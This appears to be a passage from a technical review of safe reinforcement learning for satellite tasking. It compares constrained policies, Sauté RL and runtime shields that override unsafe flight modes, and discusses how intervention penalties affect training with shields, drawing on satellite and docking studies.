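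A practical alternative is to count each dip below a margin, such as 25% charge, toward the constraint, since dips are common enough to measure. But d is then no longer a failure probability. In Reed and colleagues' tests, the share of runs crossing the margin that ended in spacecraft failure ranged from none to about one in five, depending on the policy. An operator would have to measure that share for the final policy and set d accordingly, which brings back some of the guesswork the constraint was supposed to remove.

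### Limits on each run and in each state

A limit on the average also doesn't determine how risk is spread across starting conditions. A 1% failure rate could mean a 1% risk from every starting condition, or a 20% risk for the 5% of runs that begin in shadow with little charge and no risk for the others. The difference matters to an operator whose satellite has just entered shadow with a low battery.

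One response is to learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty for risk can be high just before an eclipse and low just after sunrise. These multipliers usually come from a second neural network. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes oscillation worse, partly because the network fails to distinguish similar states and penalizes safe ones that lie near dangerous ones. On a satellite, 25% charge at sunrise might get the high penalty meant for 25% charge at sunset. The paper adds a term that responds immediately to the current violation, before the multiplier has adjusted.

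For costs that add up over a run, the agent also needs to know how much of its allowance it has used. Suppose a camera may spend 30 minutes a day above a certain temperature. An ordinary constrained policy doesn't observe the minutes used so far, so it behaves the same after 29 minutes as after none. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining allowance to what the agent observes. It starts at d and shrinks as costs come in:

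$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

Here z is the remaining allowance, c is the cost at that step, and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. If z falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal reward at every step from then on. The agent can learn to use the hot attitude freely in the morning and avoid it once only a few minutes of the allowance remain.

Sootla and colleagues made this change to the simulator instead of the learning algorithm, so it works with PPO and most other methods. They also trained a single policy for a range of limits by starting episodes with different allowances. Operators could then tighten a heat limit on an ageing camera by changing one of the policy's inputs, without retraining it.

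In theory, Sauté RL with an infinite penalty would make the agent respect the limit in every run, not just on average. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the method only approximates this, and designers again have to choose its size.

Sauté RL also cannot allow a small risk of a fatal failure. Each failure counts as 1 against the allowance, so any allowance below 1 permits none. The method then amounts to ending the episode at failure with a very large penalty. It suits limits that a satellite can exceed for a while, such as heat, but adds little for fatal failures such as an empty battery.

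*TRC* (2023) limits the worst outcomes by constraining the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. When the cost is minutes of overheating, this rules out a policy that usually keeps the satellite cool but occasionally overheats it badly. When the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the constraint is only a rescaled limit on the failure rate. If 1% of all runs fail, those failures make up a fifth of the worst 5%, so limiting the conditional value at risk to 0.2 is the same as limiting the failure rate to 1%. A chance constraint, which limits the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some budget, also reduces to a limit on the failure rate when the cost is a single failure.

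### Constrained learning on spacecraft

Few researchers have applied these methods to the resources of an orbiting satellite. In their review, Lu and colleagues name only three uses of a CMDP: avoiding debris, controlling a satellite's attitude, and planning the work of a lunar rover. The debris study counts energy use as a cost alongside the probability of collision. None of the three constrains a satellite's data storage, temperature or wheel momentum.

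*Safe reinforcement learning based agile satellite attitude control for non-cooperative target tracking* (Lu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the attitude study, is by some of the same researchers. They train a controller to follow another object in orbit while staying out of forbidden pointing zones and within limits on rotation speed and torque. The controller also estimates when an actuator has lost power or is pushing the wrong way. In simulation, the satellite kept tracking its target despite these faults. But torque and rotation limits apply at each moment, whereas momentum builds up over many orbits, so the study doesn't show whether a constrained agent would unload its wheels in time.

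The closest match for power is *Energy-Aware Dynamic Tasking for Earth Observing Satellites With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its satellite carries a sensor that looks ahead for clouds, and an agent called CADET decides when to turn, look ahead and take pictures within a power budget. A second version, CADET-PLAN, includes a conventional scheduling program inside the learned policy.

The study compares CADET and CADET-PLAN with two conventional schedulers, one with no cloud information and one with exact cloud locations. Over 12 combinations of power budget and sensor width, CADET closed 42% of the gap between the two schedulers and CADET-PLAN closed 56%, and both stayed within their energy limits. If the first scheduler scored 60 and the second 100, CADET would score about 77 and CADET-PLAN about 82.

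These results show that an agent can improve on a conventional schedule without exceeding an energy limit. How much the constrained formulation contributed is unclear, because the comparison doesn't include a learned agent with a fixed penalty. Much of the gain may come from the agent's observations of cloud cover.

*Exoatmospheric Evasion Guidance Law with Total Energy Limit via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains a vehicle to escape a pursuer above the atmosphere with a fixed total of control energy. Each acceleration command counts toward that total, and a separate network predicts how much energy the whole trajectory will use. The method could also suit the thruster fuel a satellite uses to unload its wheels, which can't be replenished either. A battery is a different problem because it recharges on every orbit, so the limit that matters is on its lowest charge rather than the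 total energy used.

Several other studies deal with satellite communications. *Constrained DRL for Energy Efficiency Optimization in RSMA-Based Integrated Satellite Terrestrial Network* makes a network of satellites and ground stations more energy-efficient while maintaining its quality of service. *Asynchronous Risk-Aware Multi-Agent Packet Routing for Ultra-Dense LEO Satellite Networks* (2025) adjusts one multiplier per constraint as satellites pass data to one another. It also points out that the multiplier method has been proved able to reach the true constrained optimum when a single agent observes the full state, but that no such guarantee is known for many agents that each see only part of it. The proof doesn't cover an imaging satellite either, because although it is a single agent, it doesn't observe the full state.

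Li and colleagues call their Titan planner "physics-constrained" in their title, but they do not solve a CMDP, and no multiplier adjusts the planner's penalty weights.

The lunar-rover study comes closest to comparing a constraint with a runtime safeguard. It combines an action mask with a Lagrangian constraint and penalties, for a rover whose tasks take an uncertain amount of time and resources. Lu and colleagues report that the combination succeeded on every set of targets tested, while the mask alone failed on the harder ones. A mask can rule out actions that are clearly impossible now, but it can't by itself teach the rover to save resources for later.

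No published study appears to compare a constrained policy with a shielded one on the same satellite, with limits on its battery, data storage, temperature or wheels. An informative test would train one agent with a fixed penalty, one with a constraint and one with a shield, then run each for a few thousand missions, which is enough to distinguish a 1% risk of failure from a 2% risk.

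## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

A shield checks each action the policy chooses once the satellite is in orbit, whereas a constrained policy alone only keeps its risk low on average. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing the shield in advance from a written rule about what must never happen and a rough model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The calculation doesn't use rewards, so a designer can change the rewards for pictures without rebuilding the shield.

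### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the idea with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres can flow in before the controller is allowed to close it again, which could fill the tank. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Near the bottom, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away while the valve is closed.

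Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a program finds such thresholds:

1. Mark every unsafe state, such as an overflowing tank.
2. Mark any other state from which the surroundings could force the system into a marked state, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only actions that lead to another unmarked state, however the surroundings respond.

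The calculation solves a game in which each move by the environment is the worst one the model allows. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the resulting shield always leaves at least one action available and interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. Both proofs assume that the model covers everything the real environment can do. If the real tank can lose 2 litres a second, more than the model allows, it may run dry even though the shield works as designed.

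### Correcting a choice or masking it

A shield can mask unsafe actions before the policy chooses or correct the policy's choice afterwards. Both versions can block the same actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds the correcting version by picking one of the actions that the masking version would allow.

Masking and correcting shields choose the replacement action differently. Suppose a policy assigns a 50% probability to imaging with camera A, 30% to camera B, 15% to charging and 5% to desaturating, and the shield forbids only camera A. With masking, the remaining probabilities scale up to 60%, 30% and 10%, so the satellite will probably use camera B. A correcting shield with charging as its preset replacement would charge every time the policy picked camera A.

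Alshiekh and colleagues suggest narrowing this gap by having the policy rank its preferred actions and the shield select the highest-ranked safe one. In the example, that would usually be camera B.

Correction works with almost any policy, including one trained without a shield. However, it can confuse training if the algorithm credits the reward to the action the policy chose instead of the one the shield substituted. Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, although Koenighofer and colleagues note that PPO and several other common algorithms have versions that do.

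The Boulder studies of shielded satellites mostly use correction, though AVS Lab's tutorial covers both correction and masking. Zhang and colleagues chose masking for NASA's Carruthers mission.

### A lookup table for competing needs

Harris and Schaub (2020), in *Spacecraft Command and Control with Safety Guarantees using Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought shields to satellite scheduling. Their satellite earned rewards for scanning the ground directly below it. As Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub describe the study, Harris and Schaub reduced the full simulation to a safety MDP, a small model that tracks only battery charge and wheel speed. They used the program PRISM-games to compute which modes keep the satellite out of the unsafe states.

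Early spacecraft shields used very coarse models. *Autonomous Image Tasking for Surface Mapping of Large Bodies* (Nazmy and Schaub, 2021) divided the states at the safety limits, and its shield intervened only when the agent chose an inappropriate mode in an unsafe state. According to Reed and colleagues, earlier work also set the probabilities of moving between states by expert intuition.

Herrmann and Schaub reduced their safety MDP to a few yes-or-no questions. Their harder scheduling problem has four. Three are whether the satellite has passed each of the warning levels already mentioned: 60% of maximum wheel speed, 25% battery charge and a data store 95% full. The fourth is whether the satellite is tumbling, defined as rotating at 0.01 radians per second or faster.

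The four answers can combine in 16 ways, and the shield looks up the mode for each combination. The table below merges the combinations that lead to the same result.

| Wheels near limit | Battery low | Data store nearly full | Mode if steady | Mode if tumbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Desaturate | Charge |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Desaturate | Desaturate |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Charge | Charge |
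| No | No | Yes | Downlink | Downlink |
| No | No | No | Policy's choice | Policy's choice |

When both the wheels and the battery need attention, a steady satellite desaturates its wheels. This puts the battery at less risk than it might seem, because the desaturate mode in this simulation also points the solar panels at the Sun. The data store comes last, even though overfilling it counts as a failure here, because the camera is off while the satellite charges or desaturates, so the store can't get any fuller.

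Tumbling affects the shield's decision only when the wheels and battery are both near their limits. The threshold of 0.01 radians per second is about 0.57 degrees per second, so a satellite that turns 90 degrees in two and a half minutes would count as tumbling. A plausible reason to charge first is that the wheels lose some of their speed when a turn ends, so thrusters fired mid-turn could remove momentum the wheels would have lost anyway.

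But Herrmann and Schaub's table for their simpler problem has the opposite entries for a tumbling satellite with wheels near their limit. It lists desaturation if the battery is low and charging if it is fine. There is no obvious reason to charge a healthy battery, so the two entries may have been swapped by mistake. Anyone reusing either table should test those rows first.

This shield interferes more than Alshiekh and colleagues' design would because it responds to the satellite's state without checking whether the policy's choice is safe. If the battery is at 24% and the policy picks desaturation, the shield switches to charging, even though both modes point the panels at the Sun.

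The table also treats 26% charge as safe whether the satellite is about to enter sunlight or shadow.

### Saving charge for the eclipse

Stephenson and colleagues use a charging rule that takes the next eclipse into account. In sunlight, the satellite must hold at least

$$b_{\text{safe}} = b_{\text{floor}} + d\,T_{\text{eclipse}} - g\,t_{\text{until}}$$

Here b_floor is the charge that should remain after the eclipse, d is the rate at which the battery drains, and T_eclipse is the eclipse's length. The last term is the charge the satellite can still gain before the eclipse, at rate g for a time t_until. If the formula gives a value below b_floor, the required level is b_floor. The shield makes the satellite charge whenever the battery is below the required level.

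Stephenson and colleagues set the floor at 25% and both rates at 100% of the battery per orbit. Suppose an eclipse will start in 0.1 orbit and last 0.35 orbit. The satellite then needs

$$25\% + 35\% - 10\% = 50\%$$

If the satellite starts charging when its battery is at 50%, it enters the eclipse at 60% and leaves it at 25%. The required battery level starts to rise 0.35 orbit before the eclipse and reaches 60% as the satellite enters shadow. During the eclipse, the requirement falls with the time left, to 42.5% halfway through and 25% at the end.

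If the battery is too low during the eclipse, the shield still selects charging. This can't add charge, but it saves some power by keeping the camera off.

Stephenson and colleagues describe both rates as worst-case estimates. The drain rate looks very cautious. Even with the camera on for a full 101-minute orbit, their satellite would use only about 42% of its battery, plus whatever the wheels need. An eclipse of 0.35 orbit would then use about 15% of the battery instead of 35%. This helps explain why their power-aware policies learned to let the battery run lower than the shield allows.

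The charging rate is a riskier assumption, because a lower rate would leave the satellite with less charge after the eclipse. If the panels delivered only 50% per orbit, a satellite that began charging at 25%, 0.35 orbit before the eclipse, would enter shadow at 42.5%. At the assumed drain, it would come out with 7.5%, so the floor would still prevent a failure, but most of the reserve would be gone.

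Stephenson and colleagues call their shield "arbitrary" but effective. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub adapted it, adding a rule that orders desaturation when any wheel passes 70% of its maximum speed. If the battery is also low, charging takes priority, whereas Herrmann and Schaub put desaturation first for a steady satellite. The desaturation modes may explain the difference, since the one in Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's simulation holds a fixed orientation in space and doesn't turn the panels to the Sun.

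They also check the shield every 60 seconds, even in the middle of a task. Imaging and downlink can run for up to five minutes, so a satellite that was safe when a task began may need to stop it early.

Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub warn that a handmade shield has no mathematical guarantee and can fail in situations its designers didn't consider. Their published formula may contain an example, because it doesn't state that the required charge can never fall below the floor. With 0.6 orbit to go before an eclipse of 0.35 orbit, it gives

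$$25\% + 35\% - 60\% = 0\%$$

Unless the software sets a minimum battery charge, the shield would let a satellite keep taking pictures when it has just left shadow with an almost empty battery.

### Building the safety model from simulations

Reed and colleagues replaced the handmade rules with a safety MDP built from simulations. Their model has 100 states, each covering a range of rotation rates, wheel speeds and battery charge. One range of wheel speeds might run from 0 to 20% of the maximum. The satellite has four modes: charge, desaturate and two kinds of imaging.

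The researchers ran 10,000 Basilisk simulations for every combination of state and mode. They chose starting values within the state's ranges and randomized other details, such as the satellite's orientation. The share of runs that end in each state is the modeled probability of moving there. For example, if 300 of the 10,000 runs end with the battery below 20%, the probability of that outcome is 3%. The 4 million simulations add up to about 23 years of flight if each covers one three-minute decision.

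The shield enforces the margins from Reed and colleagues' training rule (20% charge and 80% wheel speed). They built three versions, all with a risk threshold of p = 0.05:

- The one-step shield allows a mode if the probability that the next state is unsafe is below 5%.
- The two-step shield also counts a state as unsafe if it has no permitted mode. Adding such states can leave other states without a permitted mode, so the calculation repeats until nothing changes.
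- The Q-optimal shield estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a chosen number of steps, assuming the safest possible choices after this one. It allows a mode if that probability is below 5%.

To see how they differ, suppose imaging has a 3% chance of leading to an unsafe state and a 7% chance of leading to a dead end, a state where every mode carries at least a 5% risk of an unsafe state. The other 90% of the time, the satellite reaches a state with almost no further risk.

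The one-step shield counts only the 3% and allows imaging. The two-step shield adds the 7% and blocks it. For the Q-optimal shield, the result depends on how bad the dead end is. If the safest choices from there still lead to an unsafe state 20% of the time, the total risk is

$$3\% + 7\% \times 20\% = 4.4\%$$

and the shield allows imaging. If they do so 40% of the time, the total is 5.8% and the shield blocks it.

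### What a 5% threshold guarantees

Each shield makes a different promise about a satellite that behaves exactly like the model:

| Shield | What it guarantees after a permitted mode | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | At least a 95% chance that the next state is safe | The next state may have no permitted mode |
| Two-step | At least a 95% chance that the next state is safe and has a permitted mode | The risk starts again at the next decision |
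| Q-optimal | At least a 95% chance of staying safe over the chosen number of steps, if every later choice is the safest one | The policy may keep making riskier choices |

None of these is a 95% guarantee for the whole mission. If every decision carries a risk of up to p, the chance of staying safe over n decisions may be as low as

$$(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.05, the bound falls to about 1% over the 90 decisions of Reed and colleagues' harder task.

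In tests, at most 1.2% of the shielded satellites' runs crossed a safety margin. Reed and colleagues point out that this is below their 5% threshold, but the threshold applies to each decision, while the 1.2% applies to a whole run. The tests are better evidence of the satellites' safety than the guarantee, which would allow almost every run to cross a margin.

Lowering the threshold enough to give a useful guarantee would be difficult. A 99% chance of staying safe over 90 decisions requires a threshold of about 0.011% per decision, or roughly one unsafe result in 10,000 simulations. Reed and colleagues ran only 10,000 simulations for each state and mode, too few to measure such a small risk. Over a five-year mission with a decision every three minutes, the same guarantee would require a risk below about 1 in 87 million per decision.

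The Q-optimal shield looks further ahead, but it doesn't solve this problem. Koenighofer and colleagues show why with a small example in which the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must stay at or below 10%. A policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. But after each risky action that turns out well, the agent can still behave safely from then on, so a shield that checks only for this will allow the risky action every time.

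The shield could instead track the risk already taken and allow the action only once. Koenighofer and colleagues say that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they penalize the agent for past risks that turned out well. Forbidding the action altogether works in this example, but in other problems it can leave the agent with no permitted action.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for limiting the total probability of reaching an unsafe state. The method adds information to the state and uses it to restrict the agent's actions, which formally guarantees the limit during both training and use. The limit isn't discounted, so a failure late in the mission counts as much as an early one. But designers have to know the probabilities in the safety model, and Reed and colleagues could only estimate theirs from simulations.

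### Why zero risk left no permitted action

Alshiekh and colleagues' original method allows an action only if no possible outcome can lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) took a less strict approach, using the probabilities of outcomes to build shields for Pac-Man and service robots. Reed and colleagues also had to accept some risk, because the zero-risk method never found a safe action for their satellite.

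A zero-risk requirement is very hard to meet when risk is estimated from simulations. If a mode has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an unsafe result, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 10,000 runs will be unsafe, and one such run is enough to forbid the mode. A state whose modes are all forbidden becomes unsafe too, which can rule out modes in the states leading to it.

Reed and colleagues don't trace the result to a particular cause, but their model's treatment of sunlight probably contributes. The model contains only rotation rate, wheel speed and charge, so it doesn't track how long an eclipse has lasted. If some of the simulations start in shadow, even the charging mode will sometimes drain the battery. A zero-risk shield then has to account for the possibility that the satellite stays in shadow indefinitely.

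The ranges make this worse. If each range covers 20 percentage points of charge, a satellite at 80.1% or 60.1% can drop into the range below within three minutes. The model doesn't record where in a range the satellite is, so it allows several such drops in a row. In the model, a fully charged satellite could fall below 20% in four decisions, or 12 minutes, whichever mode it used, while a real battery would take hours to drain that far.

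In the water tank, by contrast, the worst case is bounded. At most 2 litres a second can flow in, and the controller can always close the valve in time.

### When the model and the satellite disagree

The guarantees apply to the 100-state model, not to the satellite. Reed and colleagues note that the model's probabilities come from simulations. Even a perfect simulator would leave another problem, because each probability is an average over all the starting points in a state.

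Suppose a satellite in shadow loses 0.8 percentage points of charge in three minutes. If starting charges are spread evenly between 20% and 40%, only the 4% of satellites that start below 20.8% will fall below the 20% margin. The model therefore gives every satellite in this range a 4% risk, and the shield allows another picture. It does so even for a satellite at 20.5%, which will certainly cross the margin, because the model gives it the same risk as one at 35%, which can't.

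Averaging can also make the shield too cautious, as it does with wheel speed. Reed and colleagues' model records how fast the wheels spin but not in which direction. Suppose a wheel is spinning at 70% of its maximum speed and the next turn will change that by 20 percentage points. Depending on the direction, the wheel ends up at 50%, which is safe, or at 90%, which is over the limit. If both directions are equally common in the simulations, the model gives the turn a 50% risk and the shield blocks it every time. A real satellite measures the direction of each wheel, so its shield could allow the safe turns.

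Reed and colleagues think this kind of missing information made their model too conservative. In support, they note that the three shields produced similar results despite having different guarantees. If the model exaggerates the risk of most modes, all three shields will block mostly the same modes.

Adding the missing directions would make the model much larger. Suppose the 100 states combine five ranges of wheel speed with 20 combinations of rotation rate and charge. Tracking three wheels separately, each with five speed ranges in either direction, would give 1,000 wheel-speed combinations and 20,000 states in total. At 10,000 simulations for each state and mode, Reed and colleagues would need 800 million runs instead of 4 million. Designers therefore have to choose which details matter most for safety. Even a detailed model can become wrong if a fault changes the satellite.

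### When no mode is safe

Suppose a satellite enters shadow with 21% charge. Every mode drains the battery, so the satellite will soon fall below the 20% margin whatever the shield does. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that no shield can exist for a rule that no action satisfies, and that in practice the solution is to relax the rule if possible.

Once the satellite is in an unsafe state, Reed and colleagues' one-step and two-step shields choose the mode most likely to return it to a safe state. If no mode meets the 5% threshold, their Q-optimal shield chooses the mode with the lowest long-term risk. These fallbacks are sensible, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

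The fallback is also limited to the satellite's ordinary flight modes, so none of these shields can switch the satellite to safe mode, which would make the remaining charge last longer. Adding safe mode would give the shields a last resort, but using it would interrupt imaging.

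## Should the agent train with its shield or meet it only in flight?

A designer who plans to fly a shield can train the policy with the shield on, or train the policy alone and add the shield before launch. In principle, training with the shield should do at least as well, because it optimizes the combined system that will control the satellite in flight, and the agent can still learn any policy it could have learned without the shield.

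Early work also favored training with the shield. Herrmann and Schaub say the first shielded satellite agents learned faster than unshielded ones. But when Reed and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024, policies trained with a shield did much worse than policies given one only after training.

### Five pictures, with and without the shield in training

The comparison uses the harder task, in which the satellite has 90 decisions in which to take five pictures while alternating between two imaging modes. Two policies were trained without a shield, one with the safety rule (20% charge, 80% wheel speed) and one without it. Both then flew without a shield and with each of the three shields. Another six policies were trained with a shield running, and each flew with the same shield.

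Each result comes from 1,000 simulated runs. Where a row covers all three shields, the table gives the range. The last column combines the averages that Reed and colleagues report separately for runs that completed the task and runs that didn't.

| Safety rule in training | Shield in training | Shield in flight | Completed the task | Crossed a margin | Spacecraft failed | Share of actions the shield overrode |
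|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% | – |
| Yes | No | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% | – |
| No | No | Yes | 79–82% | 0.2–0.6% | 0% | 18–19% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 85–86% | 0.4–0.9% | 0% | 5% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 62–65% | 0.5–1.0% | 0% | 54–56% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 73–75% | 0.2–1.2% | 0% | 57–60% |

Adding a shield before flight to the policy trained on the safety rule eliminated the failures and reduced completed tasks by about five percentage points. Without the shield, a failure rate of 1.4% per three-orbit run would mean that about a third of the satellites fail within 90 orbits.

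The five-point loss may also overstate how much the shield reduces performance, because a run counts as complete even if the satellite crossed a margin on the way. The goal was to take the pictures and stay within the margins. Between 79% and 88% of that policy's runs did both without a shield, and at least 84.8% did with one, so the shield may not have lowered the success rate by this measure.

Training with the shield lowered completion by another 11 to 14 points, far more than chance variation in 1,000 test runs would explain. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Reed and colleagues appear to have trained only one policy per setting. Still, all six policies trained with a shield completed fewer tasks than either of the two policies trained without one did when a shield was added later.

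The best policy for a shielded satellite can't be worse than one learned without the shield, so these agents must have failed to find it. They trained on 460,000 decisions, or about 5,100 runs, with a very small neural network of two layers of ten nodes. More training might have narrowed the gap.

### What an override teaches the agent

Suppose the battery is at 24%, the policy picks imaging, and the shield orders charging instead. The learning algorithm then has to attach the result to an action, and designers have several options:

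| Method | Action that the algorithm learns from | Reward that it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Action replacement | Imaging | The reward that followed charging |
| Action replacement with an intervention penalty | Imaging | The reward that followed charging, minus a penalty |
| Corrected action | Charging | The reward that followed charging |
| Action masking | Charging, because the policy could only pick a permitted mode | The reward that followed charging |

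Reed and colleagues used action replacement without a penalty. If the satellite can expect 10 points of future reward after charging, the agent gets those 10 points whether it picks charging itself or picks imaging and the shield replaces that with charging. The reward therefore gives PPO no basis for making charging more likely.

The shield allows imaging at 30% charge, and choosing it there often earns a reward. A neural network tends to treat similar situations alike, so the agent can also learn to choose imaging at 24%, where nothing discourages it. The shield then has to override that choice repeatedly.

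Replacement can also teach the agent something false about its actions. If the shield allows charging and desaturation but replaces imaging with charging, and charging is the better choice, the agent will learn that imaging is better than desaturation.

These effects explain the overrides more easily than they explain the missing pictures. The satellite charges equally well whether the shield or the agent starts the charging. But the shield steps in only when the satellite is near a margin, whether or not a target is coming up. An agent that never learns to charge on its own can't move its charging to a time with fewer targets.

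An agent that trains with its shield also learns from less information. If the shield replaces more than half of the agent's choices, the agent learns little from those decisions about which mode was best. And if the shield often interrupts an untrained agent, the agent rarely completes a sequence of pictures and learns what it is worth.

The safety rule raised completion by 10 to 11 points even when a shield ran during training. The shields made margin crossings rare, so the agent would have had few chances to learn from the rule, but the rule was the only part of the reward that dealt with safety.

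### Charging the agent for each override

In *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub (2026) compared several ways of training and flying shielded policies and reached a different conclusion from Reed and colleagues. In their tests, agents trained with action replacement and a penalty for each intervention earned higher cumulative reward, and the shield overrode fewer of their actions. The shielded agents also earned about as much reward as the best unshielded ones, with fewer safety violations.

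The penalty breaks the tie by giving PPO a reason to prefer charging. With a penalty of 0.1, picking imaging at 24% charge leads to 9.9 points and picking charging leads to 10. AVS Lab's tutorial on shielded training uses a penalty of 0.1 in its example. The code applies the penalty only when the shield changes the mode the policy picked.

An intervention penalty differs from the other penalties designers use because it needn't change anything the satellite does. A penalty for low charge changes how many pictures the agent will give up to keep its battery full, and a failure penalty changes how much risk it will accept. With an intervention penalty, a designer could take the best policy for a shielded satellite and replace every choice the shield would override with the mode it would substitute. The satellite would behave exactly as before and the agent would never incur the penalty, so the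 penalty doesn't change which behavior is best.

The argument assumes that the agent can predict when the shield will act, which isn't always possible. For example, the shield in Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's earlier study can interrupt a task partway through. Suppose a picture worth a reward of 0.5 carries a 20% chance of interruption. With a penalty of 0.1 per override, the expected penalty is 0.02 and the agent should still try. With a penalty of 5 per override, the expected penalty is 1 and the agent should skip the picture. Even a small penalty breaks the tie, so designers have little reason to choose a large one.

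Reed and colleagues showed that agents do badly when the shield corrects them without a penalty, and Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub found that agents do well when each correction carries one. That difference could reconcile the two findings, but it probably isn't the only one. The tutorial, which contains code for experiments of this kind, lists an original training length of 20 million decisions, over 40 times as many as Reed and colleagues used, and a network with 2,048 nodes in each layer, compared with their ten. The tasks differ too, since the tutorial's agent earns reward for every new target and doesn't have to complete a sequence.

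Retraining Reed and colleagues' six shielded policies with a small penalty and no other changes would show how much of the gap the penalty explains. Another group has made that comparison for a spacecraft learning to dock.

### The same comparison on a docking spacecraft

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, some with shields and some without. The group, from Vanderbilt University, Parallax Advanced Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory, didn't use the Boulder simulator. They trained ten agents in each of 88 set-ups, each with a different random seed, and tested every trained agent 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off.

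In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that tightens as the two get closer. The agent earns 1 point for docking and, in the set-ups with an intervention penalty, loses 0.001 points for every step on which the shield acts. The table gives results for PPO agents moving in two dimensions with one type of shield.

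| Training | Docked, shield on | Steps per run on which the shield acted | Docked, shield off | Steps per run that broke a limit, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 59.6% | 269 | 47.4% | 132 |
| No shield, penalty for breaking limits | 67.2% | 1.0 | 68.3% | 1.1 |
| Shield, no penalty | 85.3% | 242 | 83.2% | 155 |
| Shield, penalty for each intervention | 88.2% | 1.1 | 89.2% | 1.2 |
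| Shield, corrected action | 0% | 371 | 0% | 18 |

The tiny penalty cut the shield's interventions from about 69% of steps, similar to the rate Reed and colleagues found, to about 0.15%. But the share of successful dockings rose only from 85.3% to 88.2%, which could easily be chance with ten agents in each group. The missing penalty is therefore a convincing explanation for why Reed and colleagues' shields overrode so many actions, but a less certain one for why their agents completed fewer tasks.

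Relying on the shield even had an advantage here, because runs averaged 349 steps without the penalty for interventions and 710 with it. The agents trained without the penalty probably flew towards the target as fast as the shield allowed and relied on it to brake. An operator who trusted the shield and wanted to dock quickly might prefer these agents.

These agents still docked in 83.2% of runs with the shield switched off, but they broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps.

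### Which agents come to depend on the shield?

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it needs the shield to behave safely and successfully. The clearest cases came from implicit shields, which simulate what would happen if a backup controller took over after the agent's next action, and step in if the backup could no longer keep the spacecraft safe. The shield in the table is explicit, meaning that it compares the spacecraft's state with a boundary the designers set in advance.

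Agents trained with an implicit shield and no intervention penalty docked successfully in 92% of two-dimensional runs with the shield on and 34% with it off. Adding the penalty lowered success with the shield on to 73% and raised success with it off to 46%. The penalty helped much more in three dimensions, where it raised success from 50% to 89% with the shield on and from 44% to 92% with it off.

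In the affected set-ups, some of the ten agents became dependent on the shield and others didn't, although only the random seed differed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a shield always carries this risk and that a penalty reduces it. Reed and colleagues seem to have used a single training run for each setting, which can't show how often agents become dependent.

They found that agents were least likely to become dependent on explicit shields that hand over completely to a backup controller. Shields that adjust the agent's action as little as possible helped agents succeed earlier but restricted what the agents could try. The Boulder shields are closest to the first kind, because they compare the satellite's state with fixed limits or a table and replace the whole flight mode.

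Agents that learned directly from the shield's corrected actions never docked, and the shield had to act on practically every step. Hamilton and colleagues think its constant corrections kept the agents from exploring. PPO is also designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy, and the shield's corrections replace those actions. SAC, an algorithm that can use actions from other sources, did learn from corrected actions on a simpler task, balancing a pendulum.

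Across all their experiments, the most consistent method was to train without a shield and penalize the agent for breaking limits. Training with a shield and an intervention penalty came second, and with PPO it often did better than the first method. Reed and colleagues' best policy resembles the first method, and Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's best approach is the second. Both methods use the reward to encourage the agent to act safely. Speed limits during docking are a different problem from a battery that drains over an orbit, so these results are better evidence about how agents learn with shields than about how many pictures a satellite would take.

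*Learning When to Act* (2026), a study of controllers that decide how long to wait before sending their next command, also supports training with a shield. It reports that removing the shield and its penalty shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a small drone, where longer waits are better. The cart and the drone also became less steady. The shield and the penalty were removed together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

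### When training with a shield did little harm

An intervention penalty isn't always necessary. In their 2023 benchmark, Herrmann and Schaub trained satellites with plain PPO and with shielded PPO, which uses their lookup table during both training and testing. The reward didn't penalize overrides, yet the shielded agents did nearly as well as the plain PPO agents.

On the simpler of their two problems, with 45 decisions per run, they trained policies with 15 network sizes. Plain PPO scored slightly higher than shielded PPO, and its score varied less with network size. The best shielded policy still came close to the top score of about 0.8, which was achieved by a genetic algorithm, a conventional search method that is too slow to run onboard. With 90 decisions per run, both versions of PPO were still among the best methods.

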